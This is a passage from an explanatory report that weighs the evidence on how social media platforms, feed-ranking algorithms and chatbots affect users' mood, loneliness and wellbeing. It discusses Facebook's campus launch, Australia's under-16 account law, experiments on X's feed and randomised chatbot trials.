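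The study also includes an estimate that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019, assuming that its effect and its popularity among students stayed the same after 2005. But depressive episodes among Americans aged 18 to 23 rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, when most students already had access to Facebook. Gaining access can't explain that later rise, although changes in the platform or in how people used it might.

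### Checking for other explanations

Facebook launched first at selective colleges, whose students already had worse mental health. This doesn't bias the estimated effect if the gap was stable, and the researchers found no sign of it widening in the eight semesters before launch. Allowing each group of colleges its own straight-line trend lowered the estimate only slightly, to 0.077 SD.

The standard equation sometimes compares colleges that have just got Facebook with colleges that already had it. If students at the early colleges are still getting worse, subtracting their change hides some of the harm at the new ones. The researchers repeated the analysis with four newer methods that avoid such comparisons. They again found a harm that grew over time, but could follow it for only two semesters after the launch semester, because by then no colleges were left without Facebook.

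Another check compared students at the same college in the same survey. For example, in early 2006, a first-year student at Harvard had been exposed to Facebook for one semester, and a final-year student for more than three. Students with longer exposure had worse mental health. This comparison doesn't rely on parallel trends between colleges, but it does assume that the usual mental health gap between first-year and final-year students stayed the same.

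Students also don't seem to have become more willing to admit distress once they were sharing more of their lives online. They skipped the mental health questions as often as before, and their reports of eating disorders and illegal drug use didn't measurably rise. Together, the checks make this some of the best evidence that a platform's arrival worsened a community's mental health, although the interval includes effects as small as 0.02 SD.

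### Social comparison, but no feed

Braghieri and colleagues think the main cause was social comparison, in which students saw flattering versions of one another's lives and felt worse about their own. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus or had credit card debt. After Facebook arrived, students also thought their peers drank more, while their own reported drinking changed much less. These findings fit the explanation, but off-campus students may simply have missed more invitations once social life moved online.

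Facebook had no content feed during most of this period, as *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out. It had profiles and friend lists, and students looked up one another's pages. The company added News Feed in September 2006, so students in the later survey rounds had it. But every college got it at the same time, and the wave term removes effects that all colleges share. The 0.085 SD therefore estimates the effect of a community getting a social network, and it can't show whether ranking algorithms help or harm. Braghieri and colleagues suspect that ranking has since made comparisons more harmful, but they have no data to test this.

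These natural experiments also can't separate the effect of a student's own use from that of other people's. If Facebook had harmed only the 15% or so who didn't join, their mental health would have had to worsen by an implausible 0.57 SD. The effect of Facebook's launch on severe depression was 0.07 SD, close to the 0.09 SD for depression in the 2018 trial of people quitting Facebook individually. That suggests other people's use added little harm, but the evidence is weak because the two studies covered different people 14 years apart and both estimates are imprecise.

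### Australia's minimum age of 16

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, considers the law to cover Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalties.

The official study, described in eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), began with 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent. eSafety and Stanford University's Social Media Lab plan to survey them five times by the end of 2027 and to publish a final report in early 2028. They expect about half the participants to drop out at each round, leaving 450 to 560 pairs at the end. Some children also agreed to let software record which apps they use, but only 127 were still enrolled in this part at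 the end of May 2026.

Platforms had removed or restricted about 5 million accounts by the start of March 2026, according to figures in Mediaweek's *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice* (2026). That is about four for each of the 1.19 million young people whom *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People* expected the law to affect. But many children kept an account or opened a new one. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and about three months later:

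| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had estimated their age wrongly. Children can also use YouTube and some other platforms without an account.

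Their wellbeing, psychological distress, self-esteem and sleep quality showed no significant change. About two thirds said the law had no impact on them, while 19.9% reported a negative impact and 11.5% a positive one. News coverage still used these figures in late October 2026, when EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reported that courts would hear challenges to the law in November. A separate study by Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, set out to measure the law's effect on adolescents' social media use, so it doesn't settle how the law affected their mood.

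### One country, one date

The law took effect across Australia on the same day, so no region without it can serve as a comparison. The first survey took place at the end of the school year and the start of the summer holidays, and the second in March and April. Children reported doing more homework in the second survey, which eSafety thinks may be due to the time of year. If school also lowered their mood, it could have hidden an improvement caused by the law. Over two years, growing up may also be enough to change how the children feel. When mood measured from social media text changes at a known date, that change could likewise have other causes.

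Researchers could compare Australia with New Zealand, but they would have only one country on each side. Surveying more children wouldn't help much, because even a survey of every Australian child would pick up the effects of Australian news and schools. The comparison would be much stronger if other countries adopted similar laws on different dates.

Australians just over 16 experience the same news and seasons as those just under. But many of the older group have younger friends, so the law may change their social lives too. Subtracting the older group's change in mood from the younger group's would then remove part of the law's effect on the community, and measuring that effect is the main reason to study a national law instead of individuals who quit.

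eSafety plans to compare children who comply with the age limit and children who don't, while accepting that this can't rule out other explanations. A child who gets around the limit may be lonelier than one who gives up, or have less watchful parents. It might be better to use the platforms' own delays. If they disclosed when they checked each child's age, researchers could compare children who lost accounts in January with similar children whose checks came in June. This would turn the slow enforcement into something like a staggered launch in reverse, although the platforms may have checked the heaviest users first.

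### What evasion does to the estimate

The share of children with an account fell by 10.3 percentage points. If losing an account improves a child's mood by 0.10 SD and affects no one else, the average mood of all children would improve by only about 0.01 SD (0.103 × 0.10).

The three-month survey had no realistic chance of finding that. If children's scores in the two rounds correlated at 0.6, a survey of 803 children would usually detect an average change only if it was at least about 0.11 SD, given eSafety's strict threshold for significance. To produce a change that large, each child who lost an account would have to feel about 1 SD better. The unchanged scores are therefore almost no evidence about whether social media harms teenagers, and only weak evidence about whether a well-enforced ban would help them.

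Dividing the average change by 0.103 would in principle give the effect on children who lost accounts. Allcott and colleagues made a similar adjustment for people who returned to Facebook early, but they divided by 0.871. Dividing by 0.103 makes every error almost ten times as large, so a seasonal change in mood of 0.02 SD would look like an effect of 0.19 SD.

The adjustment also assumes that the law affects children only through their own accounts. One teenager told eSafety, "I am not missing out as much", because more friends were now off social media. Children who never had an account could benefit in the same way, and dividing by 0.103 would wrongly count their benefit as an effect on those who lost one. The benefit may also depend on most of a group of friends leaving together. In that case, removing a tenth of accounts would produce less than a tenth of the benefit of removing them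 all, and no adjustment to the Australian figures could show what full enforcement would do.

### Chatbot launches, bans and outages

A chatbot that opened in some countries a year before others would allow the same kind of comparison as Facebook's staggered launch. ChatGPT is a poor candidate because it opened in much of the world at once in November 2022. Later launches may be more useful if the company didn't choose the first countries for reasons related to mood and the same mood survey was already running in all the countries being compared.

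Bans give researchers a clearer date. In spring 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the data protection authority objected to how the service handled personal data. Researchers could compare the change in mood in Italy with that in Spain or France, where ChatGPT stayed available. But few people then relied on ChatGPT for company, so the national average would probably barely move. Researchers would need to identify users before the ban and survey their mood at least weekly, and they would still have only one treated country. Users could also switch to another chatbot or disguise their location, which would dilute the effect as evasion did in Australia.

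Even so, a ban could reveal social effects that individual trials miss. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, some people who gave up AI assistants took their questions to friends and relatives instead. If everyone lost AI assistants at once, people would also receive more of these questions, which could make them less lonely even if they had never used an assistant.

Outages are more frequent than launches or bans, and their timing is closer to random. Researchers who already text people several times a day to ask how they feel could compare users of the failed chatbot with users of a rival that kept working. The difference would mostly reflect how people feel when they lose the chatbot for an afternoon. Someone who depends on it for comfort might feel worse during those hours even if months of using it had made them lonelier, so a regulator concerned with long-term mood could wrongly conclude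 that the chatbot helps.

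## Auditing and re-ranking the feed on X

Studies of launches, bans and deactivations can't isolate the effect of ranking, so researchers compare different feeds among people who stay on the same platform. X, formerly Twitter, is convenient for this because it offers each user two feeds. The "For You" feed uses engagement ranking and adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The "Following" feed was chronological in 2023, when two of the studies below took place.

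### How outsiders see a feed

Every user of X gets a different feed, and outsiders can't look up what it contained. Researchers can instead create test accounts, run by software that follows, scrolls and clicks according to a script. If two accounts differ only in whether they linger on angry posts, any difference between their feeds shows how the ranking responds to lingering. But a test account has no friends, history or feelings, and a script that lingers on every angry post may produce a feed that no person would get.

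In data donation, people request a copy of their own data from the company and pass it to researchers. These files usually list what someone posted, liked or watched, but they often leave out posts the person scrolled past, which are a large part of what a feed shows.

A browser extension can save the feed as it appears on the user's screen and can also change it. Extensions generally don't work in phone apps, and many people can't or won't install them. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited from two survey panels. On the larger panel, 4,293 people began the screening task but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mostly because the rest were using phones or other unsupported devices.

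Audits that depend on volunteers can also have very small samples once researchers divide the participants into groups. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), had 51 far-left participants. They estimated that the ranking boosted posts from those users' far-left friends by 21.8%, but the 95% interval ran from 5% to 43%.

None of these methods reveals all the posts X could have shown but didn't. Auditors mostly use the chronological feed as a stand-in for what people would see without ranking.

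### Angrier posts and angrier readers

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed, covering the page so that the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then read the roughly twenty posts in shuffled order. For each post, they rated the author's emotions and their own emotions on reading it, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it.

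| Engagement-ranked compared with chronological | Expressed by the author (SD) | Felt by the reader (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.47 | +0.27 |
| Anxiety | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Sadness | +0.22 | +0.09 |
| Anger, political posts only | +0.75 | +0.37 |

Readers also felt 0.12 SD happier. Milli and colleagues had predicted more happiness but less anger, sadness and anxiety. They reasoned that companies test their rankings partly by whether users come back, and that people should come back to a feed that makes them feel good. It seems a feed can hold people's attention by strengthening both good and bad feelings.

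These effects can't be compared with the numerically much smaller 0.06 SD improvement from leaving Facebook, because the SD here measures differences among posts rather than among people.

Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, rate the emotions that authors expressed, and got broadly similar results. Researchers can therefore repeat the first column of the table cheaply on millions of posts, but they still need people for the second.

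Overall, participants liked the engagement-ranked posts slightly better than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but among political posts they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. The researchers then built a third feed out of the ten posts that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked feed and made readers happier. It also contained fewer posts from the other political side, but hostility towards that side was about as common in both feeds. This was a very limited test of ranking by stated preference, because there were only twenty posts to choose from and half of them had already been picked for engagement.

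The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so after a few years the ranking has partly shaped their chronological feed too. Milli and colleagues point out that their comparison misses this long-term influence.

### Posts at odds with users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the ranking promotes what users say they care about. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X and had them fill in a standard questionnaire on 19 values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts by the accounts each person followed, then estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

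The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with two other rankings, using a correlation that is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. People's own rankings had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values common in posts by accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values the algorithm boosted. The correlation with the boosted values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though a second study found it slightly above zero for Republicans. The algorithm boosted posts about following rules, tradition and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring for others.

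A correlation of −0.15 is weak. The method also appears to estimate a single set of boosted values from all users' posts combined. If so, the result shows that X's general tendencies clash with what most participants value, but not that X identified what each person dislikes and showed it to them.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but they also replied to posts they objected to. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so an angry reply would bring more posts like the one that provoked it. The evidence from users' own behaviour is thin, though. The researchers had 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies.

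Better support for this explanation comes from a post by Nikita Bier, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), which calls him X's former head of product. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" in people's feeds and that the company knew angry replies were causing it. The month before his post, X had made predicted replies count fifteen times as much when the post came from a friend, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

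If Bier is right, the ranking described in the PNAS study no longer existed when the study was published in August 2026, nearly two years after the researchers collected their data. Outsiders would need a new audit to check this, but X could evidently count ragebait before and after the change, and could have asked a sample of users how they felt at the same time.

### From content to mood

Epstein and colleagues didn't measure feelings at all, and Milli and colleagues measured them one post at a time. To get from either audit to an effect on mood, one needs something like

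effect on mood ≈ extra exposures × reaction to each × how long the reaction lasts

An audit of content provides only the first of these. Milli and colleagues also estimated the second, but their participants had to stop at every post and think about how it made them feel, while someone scrolling normally may barely notice the same post.

The ranking also changes many things at once, and their effects on mood may cancel out. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a 2023 experiment, the "For You" feed contained 27% more posts from political activists than the chronological feed, 22% more from entertainment accounts and 58% fewer from news organisations. The activists' posts might make a user angrier, while more entertainment and less news might improve their mood.

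Some effects of a feed may also have little to do with the reader's mood. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports an experiment in which an engagement-based feed made people see their network as more hostile to the other political side. The participants' posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly, so a mood score computed from their posts probably wouldn't have detected this effect.

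### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi and colleagues changed the feeds of 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign, without the company's permission or help. Their browser extension intercepted the "For You" feed before it appeared, sent it to a server and reordered the posts, which added about three seconds to the first load. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and about one post in ten was hostile before the experiment changed anything.

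Each of the two experiments had its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. In the second, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, and exposure rose by 23%. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days and altered them for the next seven.

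Surveys with a yellow background appeared among the posts in the feed. One type asked people how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt, on a slider from "None at all" (0) to "Extremely" (100).

| Change in points out of 100 (95% interval) | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sad | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

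Calm and excitement didn't change. In a survey after the experiment ended, none of the emotions differed significantly between the groups. The figures in the table come from the 2024 preprint. The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), also reports that negative emotions changed when measured in the feed but not in the later survey.

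Participants' expectations are less of a concern here than in the deactivation trials, where everyone knew they had left Facebook. About three quarters of participants said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

The results may not apply to less political feeds or calmer periods. The researchers admitted only people who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds were at least 5% political, a threshold that excluded about a quarter of those screened. They recruited between early July and mid-August 2024, when Donald Trump survived an assassination attempt and Joe Biden left the presidential race. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España warned that such conditions heighten emotional sensitivity. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* quotes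 a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who add that findings from one platform may not hold for another, or for the same platform four years later.

It is unclear whether a company would lose money by running the calmer feed. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts, but in the preprint, the differences in engagement were too small to distinguish from chance.

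The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a contest for alternative ranking algorithms led by Jonathan Stray, aimed to test more ideas of this kind. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford discusses what appears to be its main trial, which covered Facebook, Reddit and Twitter. Engagement fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on Twitter, so the average didn't change. Stray said the team didn't know why. Stafford speculates that Twitter had become so infuriating that users found the alternatives a respite. That could be true, but people may use a feed more because they enjoy it or because it upsets them, so these results are weak evidence about their mood.

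### Seven weeks on a different feed

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking as a whole. In summer 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to the "For You" feed or the chronological feed. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed and completing a second survey about seven weeks later. Of the 4,965 who completed that survey, about 85% said they had kept to their feed always or most of the time.

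Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The study therefore contained two experiments, one that moved chronological users to the algorithmic feed and one that moved algorithmic users to the chronological feed. Each compared the people who switched with similar people who kept their original feed.

| Change in SD (P value) | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
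|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140 (0.014) | −0.055 (0.081) |
| Low wellbeing | +0.033 (0.344) | +0.010 (0.632) |
| Conservative views on policy and news | +0.124 (0.004) | +0.017 (0.453) |
| Share of followed accounts that are conservative activists | +0.185 (0.010) | −0.010 (0.790) |

Neither switching the algorithmic feed on nor switching it off had a statistically significant effect on wellbeing, but the P values can be used to estimate roughly how large an effect the experiment could have missed. For switching on, the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 SD better to 0.10 SD worse. A harm of 0.06 SD, as large as the benefit of leaving Facebook completely, is well within that range. The test of switching off included about three times as many people and is more informative. Its interval runs from about 0.03 SD better to 0.05 SD worse, so moving to a chronological feed for seven weeks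 probably didn't help people much.

In the earlier example of 100 million people, a real drop of 0.033 SD would push about 600,000 more of them into distress. An experiment with 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed is too small to distinguish a drop of that size from no change.

The wellbeing index also measures mood indirectly, since it draws on questions such as how satisfied people are with their lives. Someone could feel irritable for half an hour on X every evening and still report the same life satisfaction.

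### Why the anger might not last

Piccardi and colleagues found clear effects on anger measured in the feed but none in the later survey, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing. The most likely explanation is that hostile posts make people angry only briefly.

The placement of the in-feed surveys supports this. When the extension added a hostile post, it put the survey in the next available position after it. In the other experiment, the control group saw the survey just after a hostile post, while the treated group saw it in the same place with the hostile posts gone. So in both experiments, the two groups differed in whether they had just read something hostile.

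That would also explain why removing hostile posts and adding them had effects of almost the same size. Removing 91% of them took away nearly ten posts in every hundred, while increasing them by 23% added only two or three. If anger had built up over a session or a day, the removal should have had about four times the effect of the addition. The intervals are wide, and the added posts may have been more provoking than the usual ones, so this is moderate evidence that the surveys mainly measured the reaction to one recent post.

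How much such reactions affect a whole day depends on how fast they fade. If a person reads N hostile posts a day, each adding a points of anger that fade over roughly τ minutes, anger averaged over 16 waking hours rises by about

N × a × τ / 960

Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would have been hostile. With a = 5 and τ = 1 minute, average anger over the day rises by 0.09 points on a 100-point scale. With τ = 20 minutes it rises by 1.8 points, though this is probably too high because it assumes that the reactions add up. The experiment provides an estimate of a but almost no information about τ.

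According to the data files for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), the later survey asked how often people had felt each emotion "while reading social media like Twitter/X last week", with five answers from "Never" to "All the time". If we treat how strongly people feel an emotion as equivalent to how often they feel it, five points on the slider equals about a fifth of a step on this scale. If answers had a standard deviation of one step, the larger experiment had about a three-in-four chance of detecting a change that big. The null result is therefore some evidence against a lasting effect in which people were 5 points less angry the whole time they were reading.

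If the anger lasted only until the next post or two, the change would be about a tenth as large, and detecting it would take a hundred times as many people. The later survey isn't evidence against an effect that small. It also measured only feelings while reading social media, so it couldn't show whether people carried their anger into the rest of the day.

The same survey did find a lasting change in attitudes. On a 100-degree scale, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. A week of hostile posts can evidently affect people's opinions for longer than it affects their emotions. It would be wrong to use the in-feed results as a measure of the public's mood, or the later ones as proof that the feed had no emotional effect.

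To find τ, researchers could send participants a short question by phone at a random time between one minute and several hours after they close X. Anger that was still higher after two hours would be a much more serious finding than a 5-point difference measured in the feed. Researchers should also place some in-feed surveys at random, with no hostile post nearby, because a regulator needs to know how people feel during a typical minute on the platform.

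### Switching on and switching off

An experiment that only switches a feed's algorithm off could miss a effect on mood that comes from switching it on. Gauthier and colleagues found such an asymmetry in political views. Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.124 SD. Switching it off didn't reverse this, as the interval of about −0.03 to +0.06 SD excludes an equal shift in the other direction.

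The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It promoted posts by conservative activists, and some users who saw these posts began to follow the activists. Afterwards, even the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had left it off. People who had used the algorithm for years had probably followed such accounts since long before the experiment, and they kept following them after switching it off.

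In symbols, suppose a person's attitude is

attitude = a·S + b·F

where S is 1 if the algorithm is on and 0 if it is off, and F is the number of accounts the person follows because of the algorithm. Switching on changes S from 0 to 1 and raises F by f over the following weeks, so attitudes change by a + b·f. Switching off changes S back to 0 but leaves F alone, so attitudes change by only −a. With the figures from the experiment, a is about −0.017 and b·f about 0.141. Nearly the whole effect comes from the accounts, and a test that only switches the algorithm off measures none of it.

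The model assumes that both groups of users would respond alike. But people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest, and may also have differed in unrecorded ways. Adjusting for the recorded differences didn't remove the asymmetry. The experiment didn't directly test whether the effect persists, because no group had the algorithm switched on and then off again.

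The largest earlier experiment on feed ranking only switched the ranking off. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation didn't change significantly. A few months without the ranking therefore didn't undo any effect it had already had on polarisation, but the ranking could still have had one.

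Mood could follow the same pattern. Suppose a ranking leads a teenager to follow fifty fitness models, and their photos make her dislike her body. If a trial switches her to a chronological feed, she will still follow the same fifty accounts and may see even more of their posts. The trial would find no improvement, and the company could report that its ranking was harmless. Leaving the platform would remove the photos, which is one reason deactivation trials may find effects that ranking trials miss. She may still dislike her body for some time after she leaves.

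An improvement in mood after the algorithm is switched off still reveals harm that is easily reversed. If mood doesn't change, a regulator should ask for a test that switches the algorithm on instead. The cleanest test would randomly assign new users to a feed with or without the ranking on the day they join, before it has influenced whom they follow. For existing users, a third group could have the algorithm switched off and also lose the accounts they had followed from its suggestions. If only that group's mood improved, the harm would lie in the accounts the algorithm had led people to follow. X presumably has the records to identify those accounts, but outside researchers would have to guess.

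## Randomised trials of chatbots and users' feelings

Researchers can randomly vary how a chatbot talks and what people discuss with it. The best-known trial of this kind is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The 981 people who finished exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, or about 11 per person per day.

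### Nine versions of the same chatbot

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic). This made nine combinations, with about 109 people in each. Because each mode was paired equally often with each kind of conversation, the researchers could compare the three modes across all kinds of conversation, with about 327 people per mode.

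Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence is how much someone feels they need the chatbot and how upset they would be without it. Problematic use resembles addiction, with signs such as preoccupation and loss of control. None of the four is a measure of mood, though loneliness comes close.

Only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished, compared with about 90% in the Facebook deactivation trial. If the chatbot annoyed some people or made them feel worse, they may have been the first to leave. The comparison between modes is still fair if similar people left each group, but it then applies only to people willing to continue for a month.

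### The results changed between versions

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that heavy users lost this advantage. One of its statistical models showed significant effects of mode or kind of conversation, but another showed none.

The second model probably treated five rows of data from the same person as if they came from five different people. It lists 981 people but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations left over after fitting the model. With one observation per person, that number can't exceed 981. Five rows per person would make 4,905, and subtracting nine estimated coefficients would leave exactly 4,896. In the worst case, where the extra rows add no information, this error makes the standard errors too small by a factor of √5, and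 a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about 38% of the time.

The October 2025 version reports no significant effect of mode or kind of conversation on loneliness or on time with other people. The closest thing to an effect is that people assigned personal conversations scored lower than those who could talk about anything:

| Personal compared with open-ended conversation | Difference in points (95% interval) |
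|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | −0.09 (−0.18 to 0.00) |
| Problematic use | −0.04 (−0.08 to 0.00) |

Both questionnaires run from 1 to 5, so these differences are small, and both intervals reach zero. There were also 16 tests, because two modes and two kinds of conversation were each compared with a baseline on four outcomes. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 56%. The abstract of the revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, which seems right. If anything, the result is evidence against the worry that steering people into personal conversations would make them dependent within a month.

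The finding of "no significant effect" doesn't rule out effects that would matter across a population. With 327 people per mode, the trial would usually detect a difference of about 0.22 SD, or perhaps 0.15 SD after adjusting for starting scores. Leaving Facebook altogether improved mood by 0.06 SD, an effect too small for this trial to detect reliably.

### Everyone had a chatbot

Nobody in the trial went without ChatGPT, which limits it more than its size does. Write L(voice), L(text) and L(none) for people's average loneliness with a voice chatbot, a text chatbot and no chatbot. The trial estimates

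L(voice) − L(text)

but anyone asking whether chatbots make people lonely needs

L(text) − L(none)

If every version made people 0.2 SD lonelier, or every version made them 0.2 SD less lonely, the nine groups would end up equally lonely and the trial would show no effect.

Comparing participants' loneliness before and after the four weeks doesn't show whether the chatbot changed it, because loneliness varies with the seasons and the academic year. People also tend to join such a study when they are feeling unusually lonely, and many would have felt better a month later anyway. A group that only answered the questionnaires would have shown how much loneliness changed without the chatbot.

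### Time with the chatbot was a choice

Participants could talk for longer than five minutes, and those who did tended to finish the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. This was the trial's most widely reported result, but it didn't come from the random assignment. Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier", citing both the trial and OpenAI's parallel analysis of conversations across its platform. Fang was more careful, warning in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* against concluding that using the chatbot more necessarily does harm. She was right, because lonely people have more reason to keep talking, and adjusting for their loneliness on the first day doesn't account for what happens to them during the month.

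The random assignment of voices can be used to estimate how talking time affects loneliness only if the voice affects loneliness solely by changing how long people talk. In that case, if people talked for longer with the engaging voice, researchers could divide the difference in loneliness by the difference in minutes. Allcott and colleagues used random assignment as an instrument in this way for people who returned to Facebook early. However, a warm voice may well comfort someone more in the same five minutes, so researchers would do better to randomise the time itself, for instance by capping half the participants at ten minutes a day.

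In longer observational studies, loneliness and chatbot use seem to influence each other. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for company, and that this use predicted later loneliness. Knowing which came first helps establish cause, but a slow decline in someone's social life could still produce both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

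Loneliness fell when Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned people to give up AI assistants. The random assignment makes this better evidence that use itself matters, but the trial mostly covered practical use, so it isn't a direct test of long evening conversations.

### Trials with a group that had no chatbot

Several smaller trials did include people who weren't talking to a chatbot. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes one that Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues ran with first-semester students. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports a trial of Replika, an app that offers a chatbot as a friend or partner. The Mental Elf, a blog about mental health research, discusses a trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed to treat patients.

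| Trial | People | Length | What the others did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC Psychology | 296 students | 2 weeks | Texted another student, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal | Only texting another student reduced loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Played word games | No significant overall effect on social health |
| The Mental Elf | 210 adults with clinical symptoms | 4 weeks | Stayed on a waiting list | Symptoms fell more with Therabot |

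The results differ partly because the trials used different comparison groups. Replika was compared with word games, which also take up screen time, so that comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the conversation. Therabot was compared with a waiting list. Patients on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so Therabot's advantage includes the benefit of expecting to get better and of having something to do each day. Therabot was also built for people who were already ill and tested on them, so its result is a poor guide to how ChatGPT affects everyone else.

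In the student trial, the researchers instructed the chatbot, called Sam, to listen actively, validate emotions and express care. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that students exchanged eight to ten messages a day with either Sam or their human partner, so the human advantage didn't come from longer conversations. It may have come from something other than the texting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on companion chatbots, points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. New students who had met their partner and then heard from them every day may have been making a friend.

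With about 99 students in each group, the trial would usually miss a difference between Sam and journaling smaller than about 0.4 SD. Adjusting for earlier scores would lower that threshold somewhat. The finding that Sam was "no better than journaling" therefore means only that a daily chat with a kind chatbot didn't reduce loneliness much more than journaling did.

The same review also describes experiments with results more favourable to chatbots. An AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People felt better largely because they felt heard. The review describes this relief as temporary, which may be enough to explain why the two sets of results differ. Asking people how lonely they feel right after a friendly conversation measures an immediate reaction, as does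 asking X users how angry they are right after a hostile post. Sam may have cheered students up for half an hour each day without making them any less lonely by the end of two weeks.

One longer study did find a broader benefit. Over six weeks, college students assigned a wellness companion app improved in both emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who didn't get it. The comparison group got nothing in its place, so, as with Therabot, expectations may explain some of the improvement.

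Guingrich and Graziano waited until the final interview to ask participants for permission to collect their Replika conversations, because people might have talked differently if they had known that researchers would read their chats. Participants could refuse, which protected their privacy but means that the most intimate conversations may be missing from the data.

### Chatbots that object to goodbye

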